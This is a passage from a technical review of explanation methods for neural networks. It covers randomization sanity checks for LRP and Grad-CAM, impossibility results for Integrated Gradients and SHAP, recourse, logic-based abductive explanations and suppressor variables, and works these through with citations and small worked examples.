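| Gradient | 0.49 | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | Map changes |

The ranking is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the randomization test. The best version of LRP was the one DTD recommends, and composite rules did equally well or slightly worse. Arras and colleagues concluded that randomization tests are too remote from the prediction a user wants explained. They suggested that the convergence might matter only in networks with very many layers.

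The exact scores warrant some caution because the researchers chose the settings that scored best on the benchmark for each method. IG reached 0.71 with a grey baseline matched to the average colour of the pictures, but only 0.27 with the black baseline its designers used. Someone working with ordinary photographs has no known correct explanations to guide that choice. Still, LRP's score is high, and a method that ignored the question could not have achieved it, since each picture contains three to ten objects.

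Arras and colleagues had explained only the answer the network gave. Sixt and Landgraf trained the same kind of network, to an accuracy of 93.47%, and computed 1,000 maps with the z+ rule. For each map, they also explained a wrong answer of the same kind, such as "sphere" instead of "cube", and the correct answer to a different question about the same picture. The map moved to another object when the question changed, but looked the same when only the answer changed.

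The network's design accounts for both results. It pairs up the locations of the features that its convolutional layers found and attaches a numerical code for the question to every pair, before the seven layers that work out the answer. Features that match the question produce strong activations, and the z+ rule passes relevance back towards the input through strong activations. So information about the question reaches the map from the lower layers, even though the layers that decide between "cube" and "sphere" have almost no influence on the map.

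Maps for "cube" and "sphere" can reasonably highlight the same place, because the evidence for both answers lies on the object in question. But corners should count for "cube" and against "sphere", and these maps showed no such difference. Using fewer layers does not solve the problem, because Sixt and colleagues had already found almost complete convergence in a network with only six. When they started from two random sets of relevance at the top of that network, the z+ rule typically produced maps with a cosine similarity above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction.

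Both groups' measurements can therefore be right. On this network, the z+ rule is good for finding which object the question is about but useless for finding why the network gave one answer about it instead of another. If someone retrained the last layers to call every cube a sphere, the explanation would stay the same.

### Reasons for a map to stay similar

The fullest defence of LRP against the randomization test comes from several of LRP's developers. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that changing a model's parameters should change its explanations, but they object for three reasons to ranking methods by how much their maps change.

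Their first point is that random noise gets the best score. SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares the averages of two patches, and the second compares their spread and pattern. For patches $P$ and $Q$, the second factor is

$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(P, Q)}{c + \mathrm{Var}(P) + \mathrm{Var}(Q)},$$

where Cov is the covariance, Var the variance and $c$ a small constant. If both patches are independent noise, their covariance is zero and the second factor almost vanishes. With variances of 1 and $c = 0.01$ it is about 0.005, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would look extremely sensitive to the model.

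The same effect can improve the scores of real maps. Suppose half the variance in each map comes from edges that never change and half from noise. The covariance is then 0.5, and the second factor is about 0.5, within the 0.4 to 0.8 range that Sixt and colleagues measured for the methods that distinguished between classes. Gradients in deep networks are known to be noisy, so part of their apparent sensitivity may carry no information about the class. This weakens the case for the gradient but doesn't help the case for the z+ rule, because noise can't explain why two maps are nearly identical.

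Binder and colleagues also show that a randomized network keeps much of its old behaviour. If only the upper layers are randomized, the lower ones still respond strongly to a face and weakly to the surface of a lake, and random weights tend to preserve that difference. Suppose one of two equally large groups of activations is ten times as strong as the other, and each group is summed with random weights drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total has only about a 3% chance of exceeding it, according to their theorem. And if the lower layers don't respond to a pixel at all, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave that pixel dark both before and after randomization.

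Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the result, preserve even more. After Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, which has such connections, the scores of the 1,000 classes still correlated strongly with the original ones because most of the signal had bypassed that layer. LRP's map barely changed, which was correct in this case. Anyone who runs the test should first check that randomization has changed the output.

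The third argument rests on an experiment with 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks. The researchers blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how far the model's confidence fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and IG, although they did worse on the randomization test.

This is good evidence that the LRP maps marked regions that mattered to the prediction. But ImageNet pictures usually show one main object, and a map that marks the object will do well on such a test even if it would look the same for every other class. The defence also uses different versions of LRP from the version that performed worst. In the paper's illustrations of randomized networks, the last layers use LRP-0 or its stabilized variant, and the layers below use rules that keep some negative relevance. None of the three arguments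 explains the result for the Persian cat and the spaniel, where the network was intact and only the class the user asked about changed.

Arras and colleagues argue that similar maps are unsurprising in such cases, because an image classifier detects the same features whatever class a user asks about, and the classes differ only in the last layer. That is a fair reason to expect some overlap, but it doesn't justify maps that agree almost to the last decimal place. The last layer gives the shared features different weights for different classes, and some of those weights are negative.

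### Tasks that hide the difference

The choice of images can also make a sound method fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point to MNIST, a collection of images that each contain only a handwritten digit. A map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network also responds to the digit, because the image contains nothing else to respond to. The two maps may therefore look alike even though the method is working correctly. The task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained model has learned and which images the test uses.

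They designed tasks in which a trained and a random network should rely on different parts of an image. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the addition. In another, they combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to classify the one that belonged to a fixed group of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, both Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for random networks.

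Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their criticism of tests on single-object pictures is sound, but their first conclusion goes too far. Training on a new task can change every layer of a network, and without the bug, Guided Backpropagation does respond to changes in early layers. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether it responds to changes in the last layers, and Sixt and colleagues' results indicate that it hardly does.

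Results also vary with the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied a smoothed version of Guided Backpropagation to several networks that draw boxes around objects. The method failed the randomization test on one of them, Faster R-CNN, a failure the paper singles out. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, was sensitive to randomization. It also notes that randomization can itself make gradients noisier, depending on how the new weights are drawn. Each result therefore applies to a particular method, model and way of randomizing the model, and may not carry over to another network.

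### Revised tests

Newer versions of the test try to keep noise in a map from improving its score. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two. Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomization test) averages over repeated samples before comparing maps, which reduces the effect of random variation. Efficient MPRT randomizes the whole network and measures whether the map has become more complex, instead of comparing maps pixel by pixel. It assumes that a network that has learned nothing should yield a more disordered explanation. An earlier version of the work, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023), found both variants more reliable than the original test.

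Efficient MPRT avoids the problem with SSIM, since the maps from a method that always returns noise don't become more complex. But because the test randomizes every layer at once, a method that depends only on the early layers could pass. To detect the fault of the z+ rule, a user still has to change the last layers alone or compute the map for another class.

Other researchers keep the original procedure and choose their measures more carefully. *Playing the Network Backward* omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism and uses rank correlation and HOG instead. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which concerns a vision transformer for medical images, reports conflicting results from two measures. After full randomization, the maps built into the model still had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals, which looks like a failure, but the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by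 only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

Smooth maps without negative scores easily produce this discrepancy. The maps $(1.4, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, 1, 1, 1.4)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.97 because they share a large constant background, but they name different pixels as the most important. The overlap of the top patches is the relevant measure for someone who looks only at the brightest spots. A single measure is a poor basis for judging a method, because SSIM can make an uninformative method look sensitive and cosine similarity can hide real sensitivity.

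*GNN-VIEW* (2026), an example of careful current practice, explains a weather-forecasting model with IG and repeats the randomization with five sets of random weights. For each forecast, it shows the random model whose map is most like the trained model's, which is the choice least favorable to IG. It also compares both models' maps with the input to check whether they largely copy the weather data, as they might because IG multiplies by the input. IG's results were stable across 50 randomly chosen forecasts and the 50 with the largest errors.

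### Reading a pass and a failure

Sarpong and Commey say that a method must pass the randomization checks to count as an explanation, but that passing is not enough. Passing shows only that something in the map depends on the model's parameters. Grad-CAM passed, but it put 9% of its relevance on the right object in CLEVR-XAI. Passing is therefore no reason to believe a particular claim about an image, such as that the network relied on the lesion.

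A failure is more informative, provided that the network's output changed and more than one similarity measure shows that the map barely did. It rules out conclusions that depend on the randomized layers. If a map stays the same when the last layer is random, nobody can use it to explain why the network preferred one class to another, or to check whether retraining that layer removed a bias. The map may still correctly show where the network found its features, as LRP's maps did for the coloured blocks.

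For a classifier with several classes, the quickest version of the test needs no randomization. The user computes saliency maps for the two highest-scoring classes, keeps the sign of each value, and compares the maps. A dermatologist whose network gives similar scores to melanoma and a harmless mole can do this for that image. If the maps are indistinguishable, they can't show why the network favored one class over the other.

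## Integrated Gradients and SHAP: true guarantees that do not answer the user's question

IG and SHAP avoid most of the faults described so far. But the fourth premise, that the derivation guarantees the property needed to answer the user's question, can still be false, even for a model with a single feature.

### A positive score on a falling curve

Suppose a model predicts how much a patient will improve on a dose $x$ of some drug:

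$$f(x) = 3x - 2x^2.$$

The patient takes a dose of 1, and the baseline is no drug. The model predicts an improvement of 1 at that dose and 0 at the baseline. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at $+1$, so IG and the Shapley value agree.

But the slope is $3 - 4x$, which is $-1$ at a dose of 1. The curve peaks at 0.75, so this patient is already past the peak. A dose of 0.9 would raise the predicted improvement to 1.08, and a dose of 1.1 would lower it to 0.88, so a doctor who reads $+1$ as "more of this drug helps" would be wrong.

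The calculation contains no error. This patient does better than one who takes nothing, by exactly 1. Another complete method wouldn't help either, since they all have to return the same number. Very different models share that number:

| Model | Score at $x = 1$, baseline 0 | If the dose rises slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $3x - 2x^2$ | $+1$ | Output falls |
| $x$ | $+1$ | Output rises |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | $+1$ | Output stays the same |

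A score of zero also doesn't mean that a small change in dose would leave the output unchanged. The model $x - x^2$ outputs 0 at both doses, so the drug gets a score of 0, but the slope at dose 1 is again $-1$.

### The question as a statistical test

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem affects every complete and linear method. They hold that "understanding a model" has no clear meaning until someone names a task, and they study two tasks. The first is recourse, where a person wants to know what to change to get a different decision and so needs to know whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. The second is the search for spurious features, where a developer checks whether an image classifier relies on a feature such as a watermark by testing whether the output varies with that feature at all.

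Both questions concern the model's behaviour near the input $x$, for values of feature $j$ between $x_j - \delta$ and $x_j + \delta$. For the watermark, the null hypothesis is that the output stays constant over this range, and the alternative is that it varies by some meaningful amount. The developer computes a saliency map and applies a rule to it, such as "reject the null hypothesis if the score is larger than 0.1". The rule may use the whole map and may involve chance.

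Two rates describe how good the rule is. Sensitivity is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, which here means detecting a feature that matters. Specificity is the probability of not rejecting it when it is true. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A rule that ignores the map and rejects whenever a coin with a 30% chance of heads lands heads has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The two rates add up to 1 whatever the coin's bias.

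According to the theorem, no rule based on a complete and linear method can guarantee more than the coin does:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Each rate here is the worst case, the lowest value over all the models to which it applies.

The result assumes that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions, as the class of ReLU networks does. It also assumes that the model can behave differently outside the range that the question is about, so the features must take continuous values and the baseline can't lie entirely within that range.

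### Why the rule can't beat a coin

The proof idea is easiest to see in an additive model, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$. Linearity, in the form that Bilodeau and colleagues use, makes the score of feature $j$ depend on $f_j$ alone. Completeness then fixes it:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - f_j(x'_j).$$

The score depends only on the function's values at the input and the baseline. (With several baselines, the second value is an average.) The function's shape in between does not affect the score.

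In the drug example, a user might ask whether the prediction varies for doses between 0.9 and 1.1. Model A rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at a dose of 0.9 and is flat after that. Model B rises to 1.1 at a dose of 0.9 and then falls with a slope of $-1$, reaching 1 at a dose of 1. The drug gets a score of $+1$ in both models. If there are other features, both models can treat them identically, so the entire maps agree.

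Any rule the user applies to the map rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability $p$ for both models, because both models have the same map. Rejecting is correct for Model B and wrong for Model A, so the rule's sensitivity is at most $p$, its specificity is at most $1 - p$, and the two add up to at most 1. The same argument works for recourse, using one model whose output rises near the input and one whose output falls.

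Models A and B each consist of two straight pieces, and a few ReLU units can compute either one exactly. A preference for simple models therefore doesn't make the rule reliable, because every model it gets right has an equally simple counterpart that it gets wrong.

More uniqueness theorems don't help either. Sarpong and Commey may be right that IG has a stronger claim to be the canonical path method because several different sets of axioms lead to it, but the impossibility theorem applies to the canonical method as much as to the others.

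The theorem does not apply to methods that lack completeness or linearity, but those methods may still be unreliable. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), for example, scores the internal parts of a language model and proves that its scores have neither property. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, and adding the same constant to all of them does not affect the method's calculations. Showing that such scores answer a particular question about the model still requires separate evidence.

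### Average cases and trained networks

The worst case could be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result. Within a simple class of models, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

A figure like that can arise from a function of one feature with two straight pieces of equal length. Suppose the slope is $a$ on the half near the baseline and $b$ on the half near the input, with both drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The score has the sign of $a + b$, but someone who wants to change the output needs the sign of $b$. The two signs differ when $a$ and $b$ have opposite signs and $a$ is larger in magnitude. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, so the signs differ in one case in four. If the piece near the baseline is longer, it counts for more in the score, and the error rate rises towards one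 half.

Training doesn't draw slopes at random, so the researchers also tested real networks. They trained ten networks to high accuracy on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For both tasks, they computed IG and SHAP scores for various features and compared the verdicts with the networks' actual behaviour. On a wine quality dataset, for instance, they asked whether the output rose or fell with a feature, and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, whether it was flat or varied. The pairs of sensitivity and specificity lay close to the line that guessing with a biased coin would produce.

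Accuracy alone would have hidden this. If the output is flat in 80% of cases, a rule that always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time and never finds a feature that matters. The accuracy of the IG and SHAP rules was often above one half, but no better than guessing with the right bias.

In some of these comparisons, the plain gradient and LIME did better than IG and SHAP. This makes sense for recourse, because the gradient is the slope at the input, which is nearly what the user needs to know when the changes are small. Its modest derivation therefore suits recourse better than the longer list of axioms behind IG and SHAP.

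The experiments are the best reason to think the theorem matters in practice. They don't show how often IG or SHAP misleads in large vision or language models. The methods might not mislead on a particular team's network, but the team would need evidence from that network to show it.

### How simple does the model have to be?

A user who knows that a model can't bend sharply can use a score to estimate the slope. In the one-feature case, if the curvature (the size of the second derivative) never exceeds $M$ between 0 and 1, the slope at 1 differs from the score by at most $M/2$. The drug model has a curvature of 4, and its score and slope differ by exactly 2. If the curvature were at most 1, a score of $+1$ would guarantee a slope between 0.5 and 1.5, and the doctor could safely take the score's sign as the sign of the slope.

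*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) works out how much a user has to know in advance for several kinds of explanation to be informative. The user starts with the prediction for one input and a class of models that might be in use. An explanation is informative if it rules out some previously possible pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. This is a low bar, since ruling out anything, even in a tiny neighbourhood of the input, is enough.

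SHAP doesn't meet this standard for decision trees of unlimited depth. When SHAP draws feature values independently, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one feature value with the applicant. In a random sample of continuous data, nobody shares an exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can therefore give each person in the sample their own tiny leaf, with any output, without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

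The same holds for sums of one deep tree per feature, even though SHAP recovers each feature's part of such a sum exactly. So the definition is strict in one respect. An applicant who learns that income added two points more than average has learned something true about the model, but still can't work out the prediction for any other income.

SHAP becomes informative when the tree's depth is limited. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so in a sample of more than eight points, some must share a leaf, and the tree cannot set its output at each point independently. But a sum of 100 such trees, a common kind of model, can be equivalent to a single tree of depth 300, and the proof would then need more than $2^{300}$ sample points.

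A limit on the slope is not enough to make gradients informative, because the slope could still change arbitrarily fast. Gradients are informative if the rate at which the slope changes has a limit too. ReLU networks have no such limit, since their slope jumps at the edge of every linear region. Günther and colleagues also prove that evidence of a stable gradient around the particular input is enough. They suggest supplying that kind of information with the explanation, and they show that collecting explanations for any finite number of inputs doesn't change the negative results.

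The objection that real models are simpler than the worst case is correct, but to rely on it, the user has to establish a limit on depth or curvature for the model in question, because the derivation of IG or SHAP doesn't provide one.

### Contribution relative to a baseline

Defenders of SHAP also reply that the Shapley value is meant to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the features, not to measure a slope. A user who wants that division gets it. In an additive model, a feature's score is also the amount the output would fall if the feature returned to its baseline value.

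When features interact, however, the scores can mislead users even on questions about the baseline. Suppose a network calls a scan diseased only if ten signs are all present, so its output is the product of ten features, each 1 if the sign is present and 0 if not. For a scan with all ten signs and a baseline of zero, IG and the Shapley value both give every sign a score of 0.1, yet removing any one sign takes the output from 1 to 0. A radiologist who sees that the third sign contributed 10% will probably conclude, wrongly, that the network would still call the scan diseased without it.

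The defence therefore works for users who want to divide up a total, such as a lender that wants to report which parts of an application account for the gap between its score and the average. But most of the uses in this literature, such as finding a shortcut or advising an applicant, involve asking what would happen if something changed. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend IG for "accounting the contributions of each feature", and a reader could easily infer from a contribution near zero that the model doesn't use the feature.

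Taimeskhanov and Garreau would rather rebuild the formula. They keep linearity but drop completeness and the dummy axiom. Their building block is a model that outputs 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. They decide what the scores should be for that model, approximate any continuous model by a sum of many such rectangles, and add up the scores. With two features between 0 and 1, one natural choice for the rectangles leads to

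$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 f(x_1, y)\, dy, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 f(x, x_2)\, dx.$$

Each feature's score is the model's average output when that feature keeps its value and the other feature varies. Statisticians already knew this quantity as partial dependence. Other choices for the rectangles give other methods, and for ReLU networks the score becomes a weighted sum of the network's outputs at the centres of its linear regions.

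If the model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$ and the input is $(1, 1)$, the unused second feature gets a score of one half. The user can tell that the feature is unused only by computing the score for several values of $x_2$ and seeing that it never changes. The drug's score at dose 1 is still $+1$.

The framework's advantage is that the user has to choose openly what to measure. It even allows a score equal to the difference between two outputs, such as $f(0.9) - f(1) = 0.08$ for the drug. This score answers the doctor's question, and computing it amounts to querying the model directly. For linear models, Taimeskhanov and Garreau also propose checking a choice by computing the share of large-weight features that receive large scores. That check requires knowing which features matter, and the best choice for one model is generally not the best for another.

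### When zero means "no effect"

People often use a score near zero to decide what they can ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues cite *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI* (2021), which used the records of 61,094 patients with advanced lung cancer to imitate completed drug trials under different rules about who may take part. The outcome was the hazard ratio, which compares the risk of death with and without the treatment. The Shapley value of a rule is its average effect on the hazard ratio when researchers add it to every possible combination of the other rules (*The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment*). The study took values near zero to mean that a rule had no effect, and concluded that many common exclusions, including several based on laboratory tests, made little difference.

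The impossibility theorem assumes continuous features, so it doesn't cover rules that a trial either applies or doesn't. But a rule's Shapley value is an average, so it can still be zero because the rule's effects cancel. For example, if there are two rules, the first might lower the hazard ratio by 0.10 when used alone but raise it by 0.10 when the second is already in force. The first rule's Shapley value is then zero, even though dropping it would change the hazard ratio by 0.10 with or without the second rule.

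The study's main finding doesn't depend on that reading, because the researchers emulated the trials again with broader criteria. On average, the pool of eligible patients more than doubled and the hazard ratio fell by 0.05. *Data-driven trial design* does something similar for asthma and the lung disease COPD. It keeps only the rules with Shapley values below zero, ten for asthma and nine for COPD, and then estimates the treatment effect again in the larger groups. The new estimates differed from those of the original trials by less than 10%. Here the Shapley values are used to propose a set of rules, and the new estimate supports it.

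Scientists often apply the same reasoning to a whole dataset by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over many inputs and discarding the features with a small average. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an example where this fails, using a model with data that lie on a ring. One feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero at every point on the ring, so this method would discard it, although the model's output clearly depends on it.

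A smaller example works the same way. Two features each take values from 1 to 4, and only the eight combinations in bold occur in the data, all equally often. The entries are the model's outputs.

| | $x_2 = 1$ | $x_2 = 2$ | $x_2 = 3$ | $x_2 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 1$ | **−1** | **−1** | 3 | 3 |
| $x_1 = 2$ | −3 | **1** | **1** | −3 |
| $x_1 = 3$ | 3 | 3 | **−1** | **−1** |
| $x_1 = 4$ | **1** | −3 | −3 | **1** |

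For real data, $x_1$ alone determines the output, which is $-1$ when $x_1$ is odd and $1$ when it is even. Yet SHAP with independent drawing gives $x_1$ a score of zero for the input $(1, 1)$. If $x_1$ comes first, the expected output goes from 0, the average over the data, to 1, the average of the top row. If $x_1$ comes after $x_2$, the expected output goes from 0, the average of the first column, to $-1$. The two changes cancel, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. The same happens for all eight real combinations.

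Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing SHAP, so that every combination of values can occur, which takes one line of code. In the example, this raises the average absolute score of $x_1$ from 0 to 1. They prove that if a feature's SHAP value is zero for every such combination, the model's output doesn't depend on that feature for any of them, and that a small average absolute score means the feature has a small effect. The second result also holds for the scores that KernelSHAP returns, however poorly they approximate true Shapley values.

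This guarantee matches the question it is meant to answer, because the researchers started from the decision to discard a feature and then looked for conditions that would make it safe. It works in only one direction. A large average on shuffled data does not show that the feature is needed, because the average may come entirely from combinations that never occur, like the patient with a fever in one record and not in the other. The guarantee also does not cover a feature's role in a single prediction.

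### Advice that jumps

The difficulty with recourse extends beyond complete and linear methods. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. A method provides recourse if its scores point in a direction that would get the user a good enough result whenever one is within reach. It is robust if its scores change continuously with the input, so that similar people get similar advice.

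Their example is the function $f(x) = x^2$. Suppose a user wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can change $x$ by at most 1. Moving left works when $x \le 0.25$, and moving right works when $x \ge -0.25$. The score must therefore be negative below $-0.25$, where only moving left works, and positive above 0.25, where only moving right works. A continuous score must then be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the user no direction even though moving either way would reach the goal.

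IG's score is continuous in their next example, so it must fail to provide recourse. For $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, the score is $e^{-x^2} - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. Someone at $x = 2$ who wants a lower output and can move by at most 1 has to move right, away from the peak, but the negative score, read as a direction, points left. At $x = 0$ the score is zero, although a step either way would lower the output.

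A more familiar case comes from van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. In a simplified version, a program squares the difference in brightness between the person and the background and rejects the picture if the result is too small. When the two are equally bright, IG and the plain gradient give every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gives every pixel a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gives every pixel the same large positive score. These scores don't help the user, because brightening or darkening every pixel equally leaves the contrast unchanged. The user only needed to know that making the background darker or lighter would increase the contrast.

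Fokkema and colleagues point out that their theorem covers every attribution method, while Bilodeau and colleagues reach more general conclusions about a narrower group of methods. The theorem also covers counterfactual explanations, which name a nearby input that would get the desired result. These explanations always provide recourse when it exists, but they can give two nearly identical applicants very different options.

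When the two goals conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness, because recourse is meant to help the user. They also suggest reporting a set of options instead of a single map, which would have solved the photograph problem. The goals do not conflict for a linear classifier, or whenever the acceptable inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Adding a single squared feature to a linear model can make them conflict again.

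### Rules in place of scores

Marques-Silva and Huang base another criticism on logic. Their paper *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a decision tree that predicts how many extracurricular activities a student takes up. The tree predicts one for every honours student. Among other students, it predicts zero for those outside the arts, four for arts students from non-urban homes, and seven for arts students from urban homes. The prediction to be explained is the one activity predicted for an honours science student from an urban home.

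Only her honours status matters for that prediction. As long as it stays the same, changing her home or subject changes nothing, and without it the tree never predicts one activity. But when all combinations are equally common, the exact Shapley value for honours status is zero, as the first row below shows. The second row is for a tree that predicts two and three activities for the arts students instead of four and seven, but is otherwise the same.

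| Predictions for arts students without honours | Honours | Urban home | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 7 | 0 | 0.08 | −0.50 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.28 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

Changing the predictions for other people moved honours status from last place to first. Marques-Silva and Huang say this happens because the Shapley value averages over every subset of fixed features and uses the numerical values of the classes.

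A defender could fairly answer that the problem in this example is the choice of output. The scores explain why the prediction is 0.42 below the average, and most of this gap comes from not studying the arts. A user who wants to know why the tree predicts exactly one activity can instead explain an output that equals 1 when the prediction is one activity and 0 otherwise. That output depends only on honours status, which gets a score of 0.5, while the other features get zero.

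That repair doesn't always work. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, there are also functions with only yes-or-no inputs and outputs for which an irrelevant feature gets a higher Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. Marques-Silva and Huang checked all yes-or-no functions of four features and found that in more than 99% of them, some irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score for at least one input.

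That figure overstates the problem. Suppose a rule approves a loan if the applicant has a high income or a guarantor, and an applicant has a high income but no guarantor. The income guarantees approval, so the guarantor is logically irrelevant. Its Shapley value is still $-1/8$, because lacking a guarantor lowers the chance of approval when income is unknown. Many users would accept that score. In 1.9% of the functions, an irrelevant feature had the highest score, which is a more serious fault.

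The alternative is to report the minimal sets themselves, which logicians call abductive explanations. For the student, the explanation is the rule that if she is an honours student, the tree predicts one activity. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same whatever values the other features take, and no feature can be dropped from the rule without losing that guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change could alter the prediction, which here is again honours status. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one.

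This is the right kind of guarantee for someone who asks whether a feature could have changed a decision. But a rule doesn't rank its features or show which way to change them, and a prediction can have many such rules. "Every possible value" also includes combinations that no patient could have, and a feature may stay in the rule only because of them.

The larger obstacle is computing time. The usual way to find a minimal set is to start with all features fixed, release them one at a time, and have a program prove for each that the prediction can't change. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels requires 1,024 proofs, each potentially a very long search. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds this up by working on a much smaller, simplified network first and refining it as needed. A user who stops early still gets a set that guarantees the prediction, though it may contain more features than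 necessary.

*FAME* (2026) also relies on simplification, and produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, where exact methods are too slow. It can measure how far, at worst, its sets are from minimal ones. A hospital can have such a guarantee today for a decision tree with a dozen features, but no one can yet produce the proofs for a large image classifier.

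## Whether a correct map may highlight features unrelated to the outcome

A logical proof that a feature could change a model's diagnosis doesn't show that the feature has anything to do with the disease. An accurate model can rely on features unrelated to what it predicts, and a map that correctly highlights them may give a doctor or scientist a false idea of the disease.

### Features that cancel noise

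Haufe and colleagues use an example in which a model has to predict $Y$ from two features. $X_2$ is independent of $Y$, and

$$X_1 = Y - X_2.$$

The best model is $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, which recovers $Y$ exactly. Suppose $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 2$, so the input is $(-1, 2)$. Because the model is linear, IG and the Shapley value with a zero baseline both multiply each feature by its weight, so the scores are also $(-1, 2)$. $X_2$ gets the larger score, although $X_2$ alone gives no information about $Y$.

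Statisticians call $X_2$ a suppressor variable. It is independent of the target but still improves the prediction, because it lets the model cancel noise in another feature.

Haufe and colleagues say that suppressors are widespread in real data, and give age and blood pressure as an example. Blood pressure rises with age, and it may also be affected by a disease that is equally common at all ages. Suppose a healthy person's pressure is 100 plus half their age, and the disease adds 20. A reading of 140 is then normal at 80 but a sign of disease at 40, so an accurate model has to subtract half the patient's age from the pressure. Compare an 80-year-old with the disease, whose pressure is 160, to an average patient, who is 60 and has a pressure of 140. Blood pressure gets a score of $+20$ and age gets $-10$. A doctor could easily read the $-10$ as evidence that old age protects against the disease.

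Lighting can play the same role in photographs. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, describe a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a recording from an unaffected region to remove noise. A map may highlight both regions.

### Which methods credit suppressors

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defined an important feature as one statistically associated with the target. The corresponding requirement for methods, the statistical association property, is that a feature gets a nonzero score only if it and the target are statistically dependent. Dependent features don't have to get nonzero scores, so a method that gave every feature a score of zero would also have the property.

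Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated the scores that many methods give on a similar problem. One feature contains the target plus noise, and the other contains only noise that is correlated with the first feature's noise. The gradient, IG, LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations all give the noise feature a nonzero score. The paper's formula for IG is wrong, but the correct score (the feature's weight times its change from the baseline) is also nonzero unless the feature equals its baseline value. Looking only at the top-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because the noise feature can have more than twice the weight of the informative one.

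Conditional Shapley values also fail, even though they take correlations into account. Suppose that $Y$ and $X_2$ in the first example both follow a standard normal distribution. Given only $X_1 = -1$, the best guess for $Y$ is $-0.5$. Adding $X_2$ raises the guess by 1.5, to the correct value of 1. If $X_2$ is added first, the guess doesn't change. The score for $X_2$ is the average of 1.5 and 0, or 0.75, while $X_1$ gets only 0.25.

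No method that uses only the model and the input can reliably tell a suppressor from an informative feature. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent in a second dataset, and $Y = X_1 + X_2$. The best model is again $x_1 + x_2$, so the map for $(-1, 2)$ has to be the same, but now both features carry information about $Y$. A method that gave $X_2$ a zero to satisfy the property on the first dataset would wrongly give it a zero on the second.

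In Wilming and colleagues' analysis, the approaches that gave the noise feature a score of zero all use statistics of the training data. One of them, Pattern, scores a feature by its covariance with the model's output. In Haufe and colleagues' example, the output equals $Y$, which doesn't covary with $X_2$, so $X_2$ gets zero.

DTD can give the same answer with a suitable root point. For the input $(-1, 2)$, the point $(-2, 2)$ contains the same noise but no signal. The model outputs zero there, so the point is a valid root, and the relevance is $(1, 0)$. IG also gives $(1, 0)$ with that point as its baseline. But finding the point requires knowing which part of each input is noise, and neither derivation provides that information.

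### Starting from a stated problem

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues argue that three common uses of saliency maps need the statistical association property.

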